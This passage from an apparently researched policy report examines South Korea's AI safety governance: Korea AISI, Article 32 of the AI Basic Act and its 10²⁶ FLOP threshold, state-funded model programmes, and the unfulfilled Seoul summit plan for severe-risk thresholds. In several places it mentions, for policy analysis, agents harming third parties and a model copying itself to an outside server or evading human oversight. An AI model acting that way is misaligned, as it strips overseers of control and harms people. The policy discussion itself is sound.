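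The other complaint is about money. Park Ji-hwan, who runs ThinkforBL, a Korean company that verifies AI systems, told Segye Ilbo that the government puts everything into graphics processors and data centres and treats AI safety as a side issue. He said that Korea was about five years behind international standards, and that spending even a hundredth as much on safety as on hardware would make a meaningful difference. Park sells the kind of service he wants the government to fund, and he was talking about the whole country rather than the institute. But Kim makes a similar point when he says that the institute cannot do every evaluation itself and that Korea needs more specialists and private testing firms.

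Kim says the institute has spent two years building the ability to find weaknesses in AI systems before they go into service, where the country previously had to respond after an accident. The 42 tests and the work with Singapore support the claim that the institute can find weaknesses. There is little evidence that it tests systems before release, and the agreement with Kakao is too recent to have changed that.

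Kim now wants the institute to deal with harm to the public as well. He expects agents to harm people who never used them, for example by deleting someone else's files or spending their money. He wants a person to approve such actions in advance, and developers to keep logs so that investigators can tell whether the user or the AI was at fault. On 12 November 2026 the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 members of the public who report errors and risks, which the institute checks and passes on to the companies. A portal where anyone can report a problem may open as early as the start of 2027. These services are sensible for a country that is adopting AI quickly, but they have little to do with the severe risks that the ministers described in Seoul. If the institute still has only about 30 people, each new service will take staff away from testing for those risks.

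## The AI Basic Act and its duties for the largest models

Korea AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. MSIT, which oversees it, has had somewhat more power since the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 of the Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risks and to report to the science minister. Article 32 is the closest Korean law has come to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but it covers only some of what the companies promised in Seoul, and it probably doesn't apply to any Korean company yet.

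### How the Act came about

The National Assembly passed the Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, seven months after the summit, according to the OECD's *AI Basic Act* (2026). Some English sources, including the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), call it the AI Framework Act.

The plan for such a law long predated the summit. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article by a Seoul National University professor, traces it to a government strategy of December 2019. Lawmakers introduced eleven bills in the Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley Park summit. MSIT wanted the law to adopt the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. Civic groups and the National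 Human Rights Commission opposed this, and the bill stalled. On 8 May 2024, two weeks before he co-chaired the ministers' meeting in Seoul, Lee Jong-ho warned that the chance would be lost if the Assembly did not act that month. The bill expired when the Assembly's term ended.

The next Assembly started over, and its science committee merged 19 bills in November. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2024), in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과*. In December the chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the law first and amending it later, and compared this to a vehicle setting off with its passenger doors open.

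Most of the Act is about promoting the industry. The amended version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists in English has 17 articles on AI technology and industry and ten, including Article 32, on ethics and trust.

### What a developer must do

Article 32 is short. If the computing power used to train an AI system reaches a level set by decree, the company responsible has to do two things:

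- identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's whole life
- set up a risk management system that monitors AI-related safety accidents and responds to them

The developer must then submit the results to the science minister, who decides the detailed method. MSIT's rules place this duty on the developer rather than on companies that resell or build on its model.

MSIT had Korea AISI, the institute that Yoon promised in Seoul, write the first guideline on Article 32. The guideline came out on the day the Act took effect and is not binding. Park considers its requirements rigorous, but also broad and ambiguous.

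In August 2026 MSIT was consulting on a more detailed binding notice. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an international trade group, describes the draft in comments it sent to the ministry on 24 August. MSIT defined risk as the likelihood that AI will harm people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, together with the severity of that harm. This is broad enough to cover harm to the victim of a chemical attack as well as to the person using the model. It defined an AI-related safety accident as a case in which a risk becomes real because of a malfunction or similar cause, or in which public safety is seriously harmed.

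Under the draft, a developer would report an accident in three steps. If it learned at noon on 1 June that its model had shut down a hospital's computers, it would have to notify MSIT within 24 hours. If it did so on 2 June, it would have to describe its first measures within seven days of that notice, by 9 June, and submit a final report within 15 days of the notice, by 17 June. The final report would have to cover the cause, the scale of the damage, the removal of any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a repeat.

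### Which models count

The enforcement decree, which the government issued on 21 January 2026, contains three tests. A system must meet all of them:

- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

The first test sets a numerical threshold. It is about 66 times the 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP that LG AI Research reported for pre-training K-EXAONE, one of the largest Korean models.

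The other two tests are much less clear. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, MSIT's September 2025 draft planned for the criteria beyond the compute figure to be announced separately. The final decree includes them but gives no way of measuring either. The second test, like the Seoul definition of frontier AI, depends on how a model compares with its rivals. The third is partly circular because developers need some assessment of a system's risks to find out whether it is risky enough that they must assess them.

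Park writes that no Korean model reaches the compute threshold and that only a few American ones probably do. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and calls such figures speculative. More models have probably reached the threshold since then, but the estimates don't show whether a model meets the other two tests.

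These are one scholar's conclusions, not the ministry's. Searches found no list or ruling in which MSIT names any model, Korean or foreign, as subject to Article 32 or states that none is. Officials may have addressed this in briefings or privately with companies. Developers submit their results to the minister and do not have to publish them, so public records do not show whether OpenAI or xAI has submitted anything.

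### Whether a Korean team could reach the threshold

In July 2026 the reported state support for Korean teams building large models was between 500 and 735 graphics processors (GPUs) each. Whether a team could reach 10²⁶ FLOP with them in six months is a matter of multiplication:

training compute = number of GPUs × peak speed × utilisation × time

The example below assumes that every chip is an Nvidia B200 with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. It also assumes a utilisation of 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Six months is 182 days, or 1.57 × 10⁷ seconds. For the team with the most GPUs:

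735 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (1.57 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 12% of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A team with 500 GPUs would reach 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 8%. To reach the threshold, the larger team would have to train for 4.3 years or use about 6,400 of the same chips for six months.

The answer holds under quite different assumptions. Even if the team used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed, and kept every chip fully busy for six months, it would reach only 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With Nvidia's older H100 chips, which peak at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same team at 40% utilisation would reach only 4.6 × 10²⁴. A company could add its own GPUs, but it would need more than 5,600 extra B200s to reach the threshold.

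A Korean company could also come under the duty by modifying someone else's model. MSIT's draft notice places the full duty on a company whose substantial modifications turn an existing model into a covered one. It counts all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Suppose a foreign developer releases the weights of a model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A Korean company with 735 B200s could add the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to reach the threshold in about 79 days, again at 40% utilisation. If the system also met the other two tests, the Korean company would have to assess the risks of the whole model, while the original developer would have no duty under Article 32.

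### High-impact AI

The Act's better-known category is high-impact AI, which depends on where people use a system, regardless of its size. It covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add areas by decree. The Asia Business Daily reported that the decree treats this category separately from high-performance AI, the models above the compute threshold.

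A company that provides high-impact AI needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results, a plan to protect users, human oversight and records. It must also try to assess in advance how the AI will affect people's basic rights, but faces no penalty if it doesn't. MSIT then narrowed the category with guidelines that largely leave out systems where a person can still intervene. The ministry said few uses qualified beyond self-driving cars of level 4 and above, which can drive without a human ready to take over.

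Park also criticizes the category over whom it protects. In his example, a company uses AI software to choose between job applicants. MSIT's guidelines count the hiring company, but not the rejected applicant, as the "user" whom the software's developer must protect. He argues that a law on AI risk should protect everyone a system may harm, as environmental law does.

The category does little to address severe risks. A chatbot that helped an anonymous customer make a nerve agent would fall outside all ten areas, as would an agent that copied itself to an outside server. Article 32 is the only duty in the Act that fits those cases, so its threshold is important even though few models are involved.

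### Penalties and the grace period

A developer that ignores Article 32 can be fined only if MSIT discovers the violation and issues an order, and the developer disobeys it. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists three grounds for fines: failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, and disobeying the minister's order to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

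The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. An order to stop is a more serious threat, because a company such as Anthropic could lose far more than 30 million won in business from its Korean customers.

MSIT announced a one-year grace period for investigations and fines, during which it investigates only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Failing to submit a report would be unlikely to qualify on its own. Searches found no order or fine under Article 32 in 2026, as expected during the grace period, but this is not evidence that companies are complying.

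Foreign developers must appoint a Korean representative if they have total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, an average of at least a million users in Korea in the last three months of the year, or a previous fine under the Act. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess compliance before launching a product in Korea, especially if they use large-scale advanced systems.

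### The duty beside the Commitments

The comparison below sets the promises in the Commitments, as archived by AGORA, against the text of the Act and its decree.

| What the companies promised in Seoul | What Korean law requires of the largest models |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework for severe risks | No publication; results go to the science minister |
| Assess risks over the model's whole life | The same, as a legal duty |
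| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | None; the 10²⁶ figure only decides which models count |
| Neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks stay too high | No such rule; developers must mitigate risks, and the minister can order a company to stop a violation |
| Give someone inside the company responsibility | A risk management system for accidents, with no specified role |
| Share unpublished details with the home government, as appropriate | Developers must submit results, including foreign ones |

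Korea thus made risk assessment compulsory, along with some reporting to the government. It did not require a public framework, a risk threshold or a promise not to go ahead if the risk stays above that threshold, the three promises that made the Commitments distinctive. Article 32 does not define what level of risk is too high. On its wording, a developer could find that its model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, reduce that help a little, report all of this accurately and release the model. The minister could still object, but would have to show that the developer had done too little to reduce the risk, with no agreed standard for how much is enough.

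The law goes further than the Commitments in two ways. Under the Commitments, only Naver and Samsung had reason to share unpublished details with Seoul, and only "as appropriate", whereas Article 32 applies to any company that offers a covered system in Korea. The Commitments also set no deadline for reporting accidents, but if MSIT adopts its draft, OpenAI would have to report an accident to the Korean government within 24 hours.

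Article 32 places no new duties on the two Korean signatories as long as their models stay below the compute threshold. Their Seoul promises remain voluntary, and the high-impact rules, which Naver has built into its own framework, cover other risks.

### Whether the summit shaped the duty

Park describes Article 32 as "in line with" the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. He was close to the events, since MSIT's leadership asked for his advice in 2021 and he later worked on proposals to amend the Act. But his description doesn't show that the article came from the declarations, and he cites only the declarations themselves, not any committee report or minutes that mention them.

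According to Park, the provision was partly inspired by California's Senate Bill 1047, a proposed law on the safety of very large models that the state's governor vetoed. That bill also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By contrast, the companies in Seoul defined frontier AI by what a model can do and gave no compute figure. The European Union's AI Act is another likely source. Korean drafters used it as a model for the law as a whole, and Park pairs Article 32 with two of the EU act's articles on general-purpose models.

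There is some evidence that the summit influenced the law. Article 32's wording, to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, is close to the first part of the Commitments. The timing fits, because the merged bill took shape in the six months after the summit. On 31 October 2024, four civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, published an opinion on eleven pending bills, so lawmakers were still proposing and revising texts while the Commitments were new. MSIT, which co-hosted the summit, also worked closely with the Assembly's science committee on the law.

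This evidence is circumstantial. Phrases such as "identify, assess and mitigate" were common in AI policy by 2024, and the same officials followed the debates in Brussels, California and London. Comparing the earlier bills would help settle whether the duty came from the summit, since a compute-based safety duty in the February 2023 version would rule that out. The summit may have made the duty easier to include, but no available document shows that it was the reason.

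MSIT announced on 15 January 2025 that it was drafting a guideline on the safety duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced drafting of guideline*. It presented the draft decree in September 2025, under the new government of President Lee Jae-myung, giving reasons related to industry.

### The case for a light duty

Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported in September 2025 that MSIT's principle was "minimum necessary regulation", with a period of guidance before any fines. Its *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported that when the ministry opened a revised draft for comment that November, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, described the decree as a cornerstone for making Korea a global leader in AI. Korea is trying to catch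 up with much richer American and Chinese developers, and a rule that slowed only Korean companies would not make the most dangerous models safer. Korean start-ups complained that they were unprepared for the law. On this view, a threshold that spares every Korean developer is an advantage.

Some American critics thought that even this went too far. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the think tank ITIF warned against "blunt regulatory triggers". In the Korean edition, Kim and Omar name compute thresholds among the rules that add paperwork rather than real accountability. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, began with concerns about labelling, high-impact AI and impact assessments, which affect far more of its members than Article 32 does.

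BSA made the most detailed case. Its members include Amazon Web Services, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which are signatories of the Seoul Commitments or subsidiaries of signatories. Its best argument is that a business that fine-tunes an open model could become responsible under the draft notice for the risks of the entire model, even though it does not know what data the original developer used or what faults the developer found. BSA wants such a business to answer only for the risks its own changes create.

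BSA also objects that the definition of an accident could include a wrong answer. Companies might then report so many trivial errors that officials would miss the serious ones, or they might look for fewer risks to have fewer to report. BSA would limit accidents to concrete, severe harm such as death, serious injury or major property damage. This seems right, and it would bring the reporting duty closer to the severe risks that governments discussed in Seoul.

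BSA's complaint about the 24-hour deadline is weaker. By its account, California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and allows 15 days otherwise. The European Union allows 15 days for most serious incidents and two days for the worst. MSIT could keep the 24-hour deadline for emergencies and give companies longer in other cases. BSA also asks MSIT to drop the fixed deadline for the final report, but without one a developer could leave an investigation open indefinitely.

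### The case that the duty is empty

*Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reports that when the November draft came out, the newspaper Hankyung summed up the two sides as "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness". Min, a privacy lawyer, put the first position more bluntly in the title of an opinion article, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The day after the Act took effect, four civic groups accused the government of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. Their campaign had focused mainly on people affected by AI decisions and on banning certain uses, as the EU does, rather than on severe risks from the largest models, so Article 32 had fewer critics than the rest of the Act.

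Park thinks the Act regulates too much overall and in the wrong places, but he still wants MSIT to reconsider the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Newer models become more capable by using more computing power while they work on a question, and the decree counts only the computing power used in training. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, let it reason for hours on each task, and outperform a larger model without reaching the threshold. Park discloses that he sat on the committee that ordered changes to the Act and that MSIT funded his study, but neither gives him an obvious reason to exaggerate this point.

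The criticism that the duty is empty is correct for Korean developers in 2026. It is partly correct for American developers, because some of their models probably meet the compute threshold. But the vague additional criteria, the grace period and the lack of publication make it impossible to tell whether the duty has had any effect.

The argument about burdens is also less convincing here than elsewhere in the Act. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, K-EXAONE would meet the compute criterion, but LG AI Research already tests its models against its own list of risks, so a report to the minister would mostly describe work it has done. However, a lower threshold would also cover large models with no dangerous abilities. A better rule might use compute only to decide which developers must run a few tests for dangerous capabilities, and reserve the heavier duties for models that do badly on them.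 That would be closer to the Commitments, in which the companies promised to judge their models by risk.

### Amendments up to late 2026

The Act has changed several times, mostly in ways that do not concern safety. In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee, proposed postponing enforcement by three years, but the committee did not support the proposal. The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it had taken effect. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (Shin & Kim, 2026) describes the remaining parts, due in force on 21 July 2026, as measures to promote the industry and the use of AI in the public sector. The accompanying changes to the decree also added job seekers, farmers and others to the definition of people at a disadvantage in using AI.

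The government's own advisers on the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) were more critical. In Item 34 of its action plan, the committee said the Act's regulatory provisions lack clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with international practice. It considered delaying the law but settled for fixing it after it took effect, partly because a delay would have required consulting the Assembly. It told MSIT to protect the people AI affects instead of its "users", to divide duties more clearly between developers and the companies that use their systems, and to improve the labelling rules. None of the changes Park lists from Item 34 mentions Article 32 or the compute threshold.

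The threshold may still come up in the study group that MSIT launched in March 2026 with academics, industry associations and civic groups. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable measure, whether the duty should apply to models or whole systems, and who should bear it. It asked MSIT to postpone the binding notice until the group finished. Searches found neither a final notice nor a conclusion from the group, so by late 2026 developers apparently still had only the non-binding guideline on what an Article 32 report should contain.

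## Safety in Korea's state-funded AI model programmes

Article 32 probably covers no Korean company yet, but the government can also influence the country's AI developers because it funds part of their work. Without a new law, MSIT could have required every team it supports to publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds and let Korea AISI test its models before release. These conditions would also have covered companies that never signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. No available document shows that the ministry imposed them, but the calls for applications and scoring criteria, where they would appear, still need checking.

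### The competition for a Korean model

MSIT launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025 to develop a homegrown foundation model, which is a large general model that developers can adapt for many uses. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, teams compete in rounds. The weakest are eliminated, and the winners receive government-owned GPUs and other support. The goal is a model with about 95% of the performance of the world's best.

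The ministry began with five teams. In August 2026 it announced the results of the second-stage evaluation, which left three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. Naver, Kakao and Motif Technologies had been eliminated for failing to meet the criteria, which caused some controversy, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027.

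Naver's exit means that none of the remaining teams has signed the Commitments. LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed the weaker Seoul AI Business Pledge, and Upstage is on neither list.

The 95% target rises whenever a foreign developer releases a better model. For example, if the world's best model scores 50 on a test when a Korean team starts work and 60 when the team finishes, the target rises from 47.5 to 57. A team that scores 48 would beat the original target but reach only 80% of the leader's score.

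The Commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a Korean model that exactly met the 95% target would fall just short. Even if its developer had signed the Commitments, it could argue that it did not have to set risk thresholds for the model, although the model would probably pose most of the same dangers as the leading one.

### What the teams had to do about safety

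Korea AISI's director counted a safety evaluation of the competing models among the institute's achievements, which is some evidence that one took place. It is unclear what the testers looked for, or whether a team could lose points or its place because of the results.

Even a safety score might not have made much difference. If safety counted for 5 points out of 100, a careless team could make up the loss by doing slightly better at mathematics or coding. A minimum safety mark would be stricter, since a team below it would be eliminated however capable its model was. Neither would match the promise in the Commitments unless the tests covered severe risks and the team had to say in advance what result would stop a release.

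One clause of the application guidelines is public because Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, quoted it to reporters. It allows the ministry to adjust or suspend support "depending on the government's budget situation". The ministry could have written a similar clause about safety, but Ryu would have had no reason to mention it because he was answering complaints about a change of plan.

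It is also unclear whether MSIT asked LG AI Research, SK Telecom or Upstage to join the Commitments. There was a precedent for joining late, as four foreign companies had done so by February 2025. An invitation from a ministry that was providing GPUs would have been hard to refuse, and it could have been made privately.

Press reports on the public dispute over the project weakly suggest that safety did not weigh heavily in its scoring. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said in 2026 that the project's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". In the reports, lawmakers, professors and people in the industry complained about performance, wasted money and the damage to companies that had lost, but none of them mentioned safety. If safety had weighed heavily, a losing team or its supporters might well have said so. However, a few articles about the project's future are a poor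 guide to its scoring rules.

### The action plan for 2026 to 2028

The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) set out the government's expectations of the models in the action plan it published with MSIT in February 2026. The plan has 99 tasks with 326 recommendations, and MSIT is responsible for 121 of the recommendations.

Task 27 gives MSIT until the end of 2027 to secure a Korean foundation model that can compete internationally. The committee argues that dependence on models from a few countries or companies puts security, the economy and control over data at risk. It wants the Korean model to become national infrastructure for public administration, education, health and care.

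The committee attaches no safety condition to Task 27, but it deals with safety in other tasks, and two of these concern the sovereign models directly:

| Task | What the committee recommends | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A system for continuously checking homegrown AI models | MSIT | End of 2026 |
| 10 | Measures against agents that malfunction, misuse permissions or get round rules | MSIT and the privacy regulator | End of 2026 |
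| 11 | Preparation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats caused by AI | National Intelligence Service, with other agencies | None |
| 11 | Red-teaming and a permanent hacking test bed for the public sector | National Intelligence Service | Mid-2027 |
| 30 | Help to build safety and fairness into the sovereign model from an early stage | Health ministry | None |
| 99 | A comprehensive plan for the safety of advanced AI, with evaluation over the whole life cycle | MSIT and Korea AISI | End of 2026 |
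| 99 | An "AI safety framework" compatible with foreign rules | Korea AISI | End of 2026 |

The check on homegrown models in Task 10 comes closest to a safety condition. But it is part of a set of cybersecurity recommendations, and the committee does not say what the ministry should check for or what should happen to a model that fails. Korea AISI would develop the framework in Task 99, whereas the companies at the Seoul summit had promised to develop their own.

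The committee responded to one of the two examples of severe risk that the ministers gave in Seoul, the danger that AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It told the intelligence service to work on this danger with the disease control agency, the nuclear safety commission and several ministries, using new technology and international cooperation. The recommendation places no duty on the companies whose models might create the danger. The measures on agents only mildly address the other example, a model that escapes human oversight.

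None of these tasks includes a sum of money for AI safety. The closest is Task 10's target of raising spending on new security technology, including AI and quantum technology, to about 3% of the total research and development budget by the end of 2030, though much of that could go to encryption. By contrast, the committee put a figure in the title of Task 45, which calls for a fund of at least 150 trillion won to help build large AI companies.

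In Task 99, the committee also calls AI safety a field in which Korea should lead the world, and lists three past achievements: taking part in the British safety summit, producing a statement of intent on international cooperation in AI safety science, and founding Korea AISI. The second is almost certainly the Seoul Statement of Intent, whose title it closely follows. The committee does not mention that Korea hosted the next summit, which produced the statement. Nor does it mention the company commitments or the plan to develop thresholds, either in this task or in the tasks on the sovereign model and on security threats.

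In Task 33, the committee wants Korea to move from control in advance to support afterwards, allowing everything that isn't specifically banned. Compulsory tests before release would fit badly with that approach. In Task 32, it asks MSIT for a bill that would let developers of models such as the sovereign ones train on copyrighted works, because those models benefit the public. The government was therefore prepared to treat state-backed models as a special legal category, and it could have attached safety duties to that category.

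### A new government, then Claude Mythos

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and President Lee Jae-myung took office on 4 June. The sovereign model project began the same month, and the new National AI Strategy Committee started work on 8 September.

The effect on spending and ambition is fairly clear. In July 2026, looking back on his first year as minister, Bae said people used to ask why Korea needed its own AI and whether the government should buy GPUs for companies, but that a consensus had since formed. At the same briefing, reported by Herald Business, his vice minister Koo Hyeok-chae said the government had raised the research budget to a record high after cuts under the previous administration.

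It is harder to show that the change of government weakened Korea's work on safety. Korea AISI and the AI Basic Act both date from Yoon's time and survived the change, and MSIT already had a policy of light regulation before it. The new government may have left the Seoul summit out of Task 99 because it had less reason to advertise an event Yoon had co-chaired, but careless drafting would explain the omission equally well.

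Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026, had a more visible effect. Ryu said that models had improved much faster since then and Korean models had fallen further behind, so the ministry had to consider whether to keep its original target. In May and June it consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale. Companies of that kind would probably receive the money, though the advice may still have been sound.

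Mythos seems to have led the government to move faster on an idea it already had. In the February action plan, the committee had asked MSIT for a plan to use state GPUs for a "global frontier AI" project. Task 13 called for the ministry to found a national institute for superintelligence by the end of 2026, which would work on artificial general intelligence. The committee's list of the institute's needs included researchers, money, independence and legislation, but not safety.

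In June, MSIT also signed its agreement with Anthropic. The ministry responded to the new generation of models by cooperating with their developers on safety while also planning to build a rival model.

### The frontier programme

In July 2026, Bae announced the rival, a frontier-class model separate from the sovereign project that would need at least 3.5 trillion won. The figure had grown to 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) by the time the government sent its 2027 budget proposal to the National Assembly. GPUs account for 3.85 trillion won of this, and the ministry had not yet decided how to distribute them. If it gave most of them to one team, that team could plausibly exceed the compute threshold in Article 32.

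For several weeks it was unclear whether the older project would survive. In August the ministry promised a "complete overhaul" of it, and reports followed that officials might cancel the final round and set up a special company to build the frontier model. The ministry replied that it had not decided to do either. Bae wrote on Facebook that not all AI in industry had to be a massive frontier model, and that companies also needed models that met their own cost, speed and security needs.

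By autumn the ministry had settled on two tracks, the sovereign models and a frontier programme. The third-stage evaluation of the sovereign models is under way, and the two finalists will continue to receive support, though the ministry may change the amount and form. It is also considering incentives or priority for finalists that join the frontier programme. Applications for that programme open after the Assembly passes the budget at the end of the year. Ryu said development could start as early as February, while The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* gives March 2027.

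Critics doubt that the two programmes can stay distinct. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the other programme with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state what the frontier model is for and how long it should take, because next year's frontier will be different from today's. He also suggests improving existing models, which may be faster than building new ones. Kim Sun-min, a Rebuilding Korea Party member of the Assembly's science committee, objected that the government had promised two separate programmes and then submitted a combined plan. The ministry answered that it had set aside no separate GPU budget for the sovereign project this year, and that next year's proposal covers the project's staff costs.

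Ryu defended the original competition by asking what expert could have predicted a year like 2026. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected that excuse because American and Chinese models were already advancing when the government designed the project. Ryu also said the competition had helped a Korean model reach third place worldwide in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, though he is not on record as naming the model or the ranking.

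### Frontier capability as a security need

At the Assembly's annual audit, Bae said that Korea needed the new programme to solve problems that had been beyond humanity and to respond to cybersecurity threats. His other reasons are that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become far wider, and that he hopes to lead a coalition of countries that do not want to depend on the United States or China.

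The security argument for state-funded models is serious. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, and a country that rents one from a foreign company can lose access if the company or that company's government restricts it. Korean hospitals, banks and ministries would then face attackers with better tools than their own.

But a model that can find weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers. If the programme meets the goals Bae has set, Korea will own a model with the kind of dangerous capability the Commitments were meant to control. The danger would be greater if the developer released the weights, as LG AI Research did with K-EXAONE. Bae has said he wants the sovereign models to approach the level of the open-weight models used around the world, but the ministry has not announced whether the frontier model would be open.

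Suppose a team finishes a model in late 2027 that can break into company networks without human help. Under a condition based on the Commitments, the team would have stated in its application what level of hacking ability it considered intolerable. Korea AISI would test the model before release, and the ministry would withhold further GPU time until safeguards brought the risk below that level. Without that condition, the team could publish the weights, and it would have to report to the ministry if the model met all the tests in Article 32.

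The objections to a condition are stronger for the sovereign models than for the frontier programme. The teams in the competition are trying to catch up with developers that have far more money, and their models may be too weak to pose severe risks. Extra paperwork would slow them down, and changing the rules before the last round would be unfair because they have planned around the old ones. For these models, a safety test by Korea AISI before release would probably be enough.

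None of this applies to a programme that has not yet chosen its teams. Publishing a framework would also take applicants little work, since Naver produced its first one within weeks. MSIT would have to let Korea AISI judge a model on which the ministry had spent trillions of won, so an outside panel should probably share that decision. The ministry can still write these measures into the guidelines for applicants, which it has to publish before the first GPUs go out in early 2027.

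## The promise to agree thresholds for severe risks, and the summits after Seoul

To write such a condition into the frontier programme, MSIT would first have to decide how much hacking ability is intolerable. In May 2024 the ministers in Seoul planned to answer such questions together, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The governments that met in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026 agreed no thresholds. Korea signed the final texts of both summits, and neither mentions the plan.

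### What the ministers wanted to define

In the AI Seoul Summit's joint statement, ministers gave as their first example of a severe risk a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors", such as terrorists, with chemical or biological weapons. They referred to the treaties that ban these weapons and to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prevent such groups from getting them.

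The second severe risk was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Testers can check for the capability by, for example, telling a model to copy itself to another server, but they can only find the propensity by watching the model through many tasks to see whether it sometimes does so unasked. The ministers acknowledged that they needed more data on systems that act by themselves.

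They did not define "meaningfully", which a threshold would have had to do. Suppose testers ask 50 people with ordinary chemistry training to plan the synthesis of a toxic substance. Three produce a workable plan with a search engine, and twelve do with the model. One government might call this a severe risk because four times as many people succeeded. Another might disagree because making a weapon takes much more than a written plan. A shared threshold would settle which test to use and what result counts as severe.

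Governments and companies also meant different things by a threshold. The ministers wanted to find the level at which a risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", so testers would presumably have to judge a model with its refusals and filters switched off. A developer could still release a model above that level if its safeguards worked. In the UK government's press release, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the companies' thresholds as the points beyond which they would not release a model. If governments had agreed thresholds, outsiders could have compared them with the companies' own, which many reviewers found vague.

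The ministers listed other factors that might affect the assessment, including how well the safeguards withstand attack, what larger system the model is part of and how many people it reaches. Considering these factors is sensible, but it makes a single threshold harder to agree, because the same model could be acceptable in a laboratory tool with restricted access and too dangerous as a free download.

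Twenty-seven countries and the European Union backed the promise to agree thresholds, but no country took the lead on the work, and the ministers set up no drafting group. The ministers also looked forward to the full version of the international scientific report on AI safety before the French summit, and it came out on time in January 2025. That report did have a chair, Yoshua Bengio, who later told the UN Security Council that more than 100 experts had worked on it.

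In his comment for the British press release, Korea's minister, Lee Jong-ho, spoke of closer cooperation among safety institutes and of sharing experience with low-power AI chips. He did not mention thresholds, although Donelan did.

### Korea in Paris

Yoo Sang-im, who had succeeded Lee as science minister, led the Korean delegation to Paris. Naver's chief executive and Samsung Electronics' chief technical officer also planned to attend, and the organisers had invited Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, according to The Korea Times (2025). Bae became science minister later that year.

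Yoo took part in a session on competitiveness and sustainability. He warned that AI systems already used as much electricity as an entire country and that their consumption might grow tenfold, as Asia Business Daily's *Power Consumption May Increase Up to 10 Times with AI* reports. As a solution, he pointed to the low-power AI chips Korea was working on, which the government also wanted to use in a planned National AI Computing Center. He also presented the AI Basic Act, which the Assembly had passed six weeks earlier, and met officials from the United States, the European Union and Singapore, according to Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*.

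Yoo thus followed up the part of the Seoul ministerial statement that encouraged low-power chips, and kept Lee's promise to share Korean experience with them. Neither article mentions thresholds or severe risks, but reporters might have left out a technical point in favour of a striking figure about electricity, or Korean officials may have raised thresholds in a meeting that no newspaper covered.

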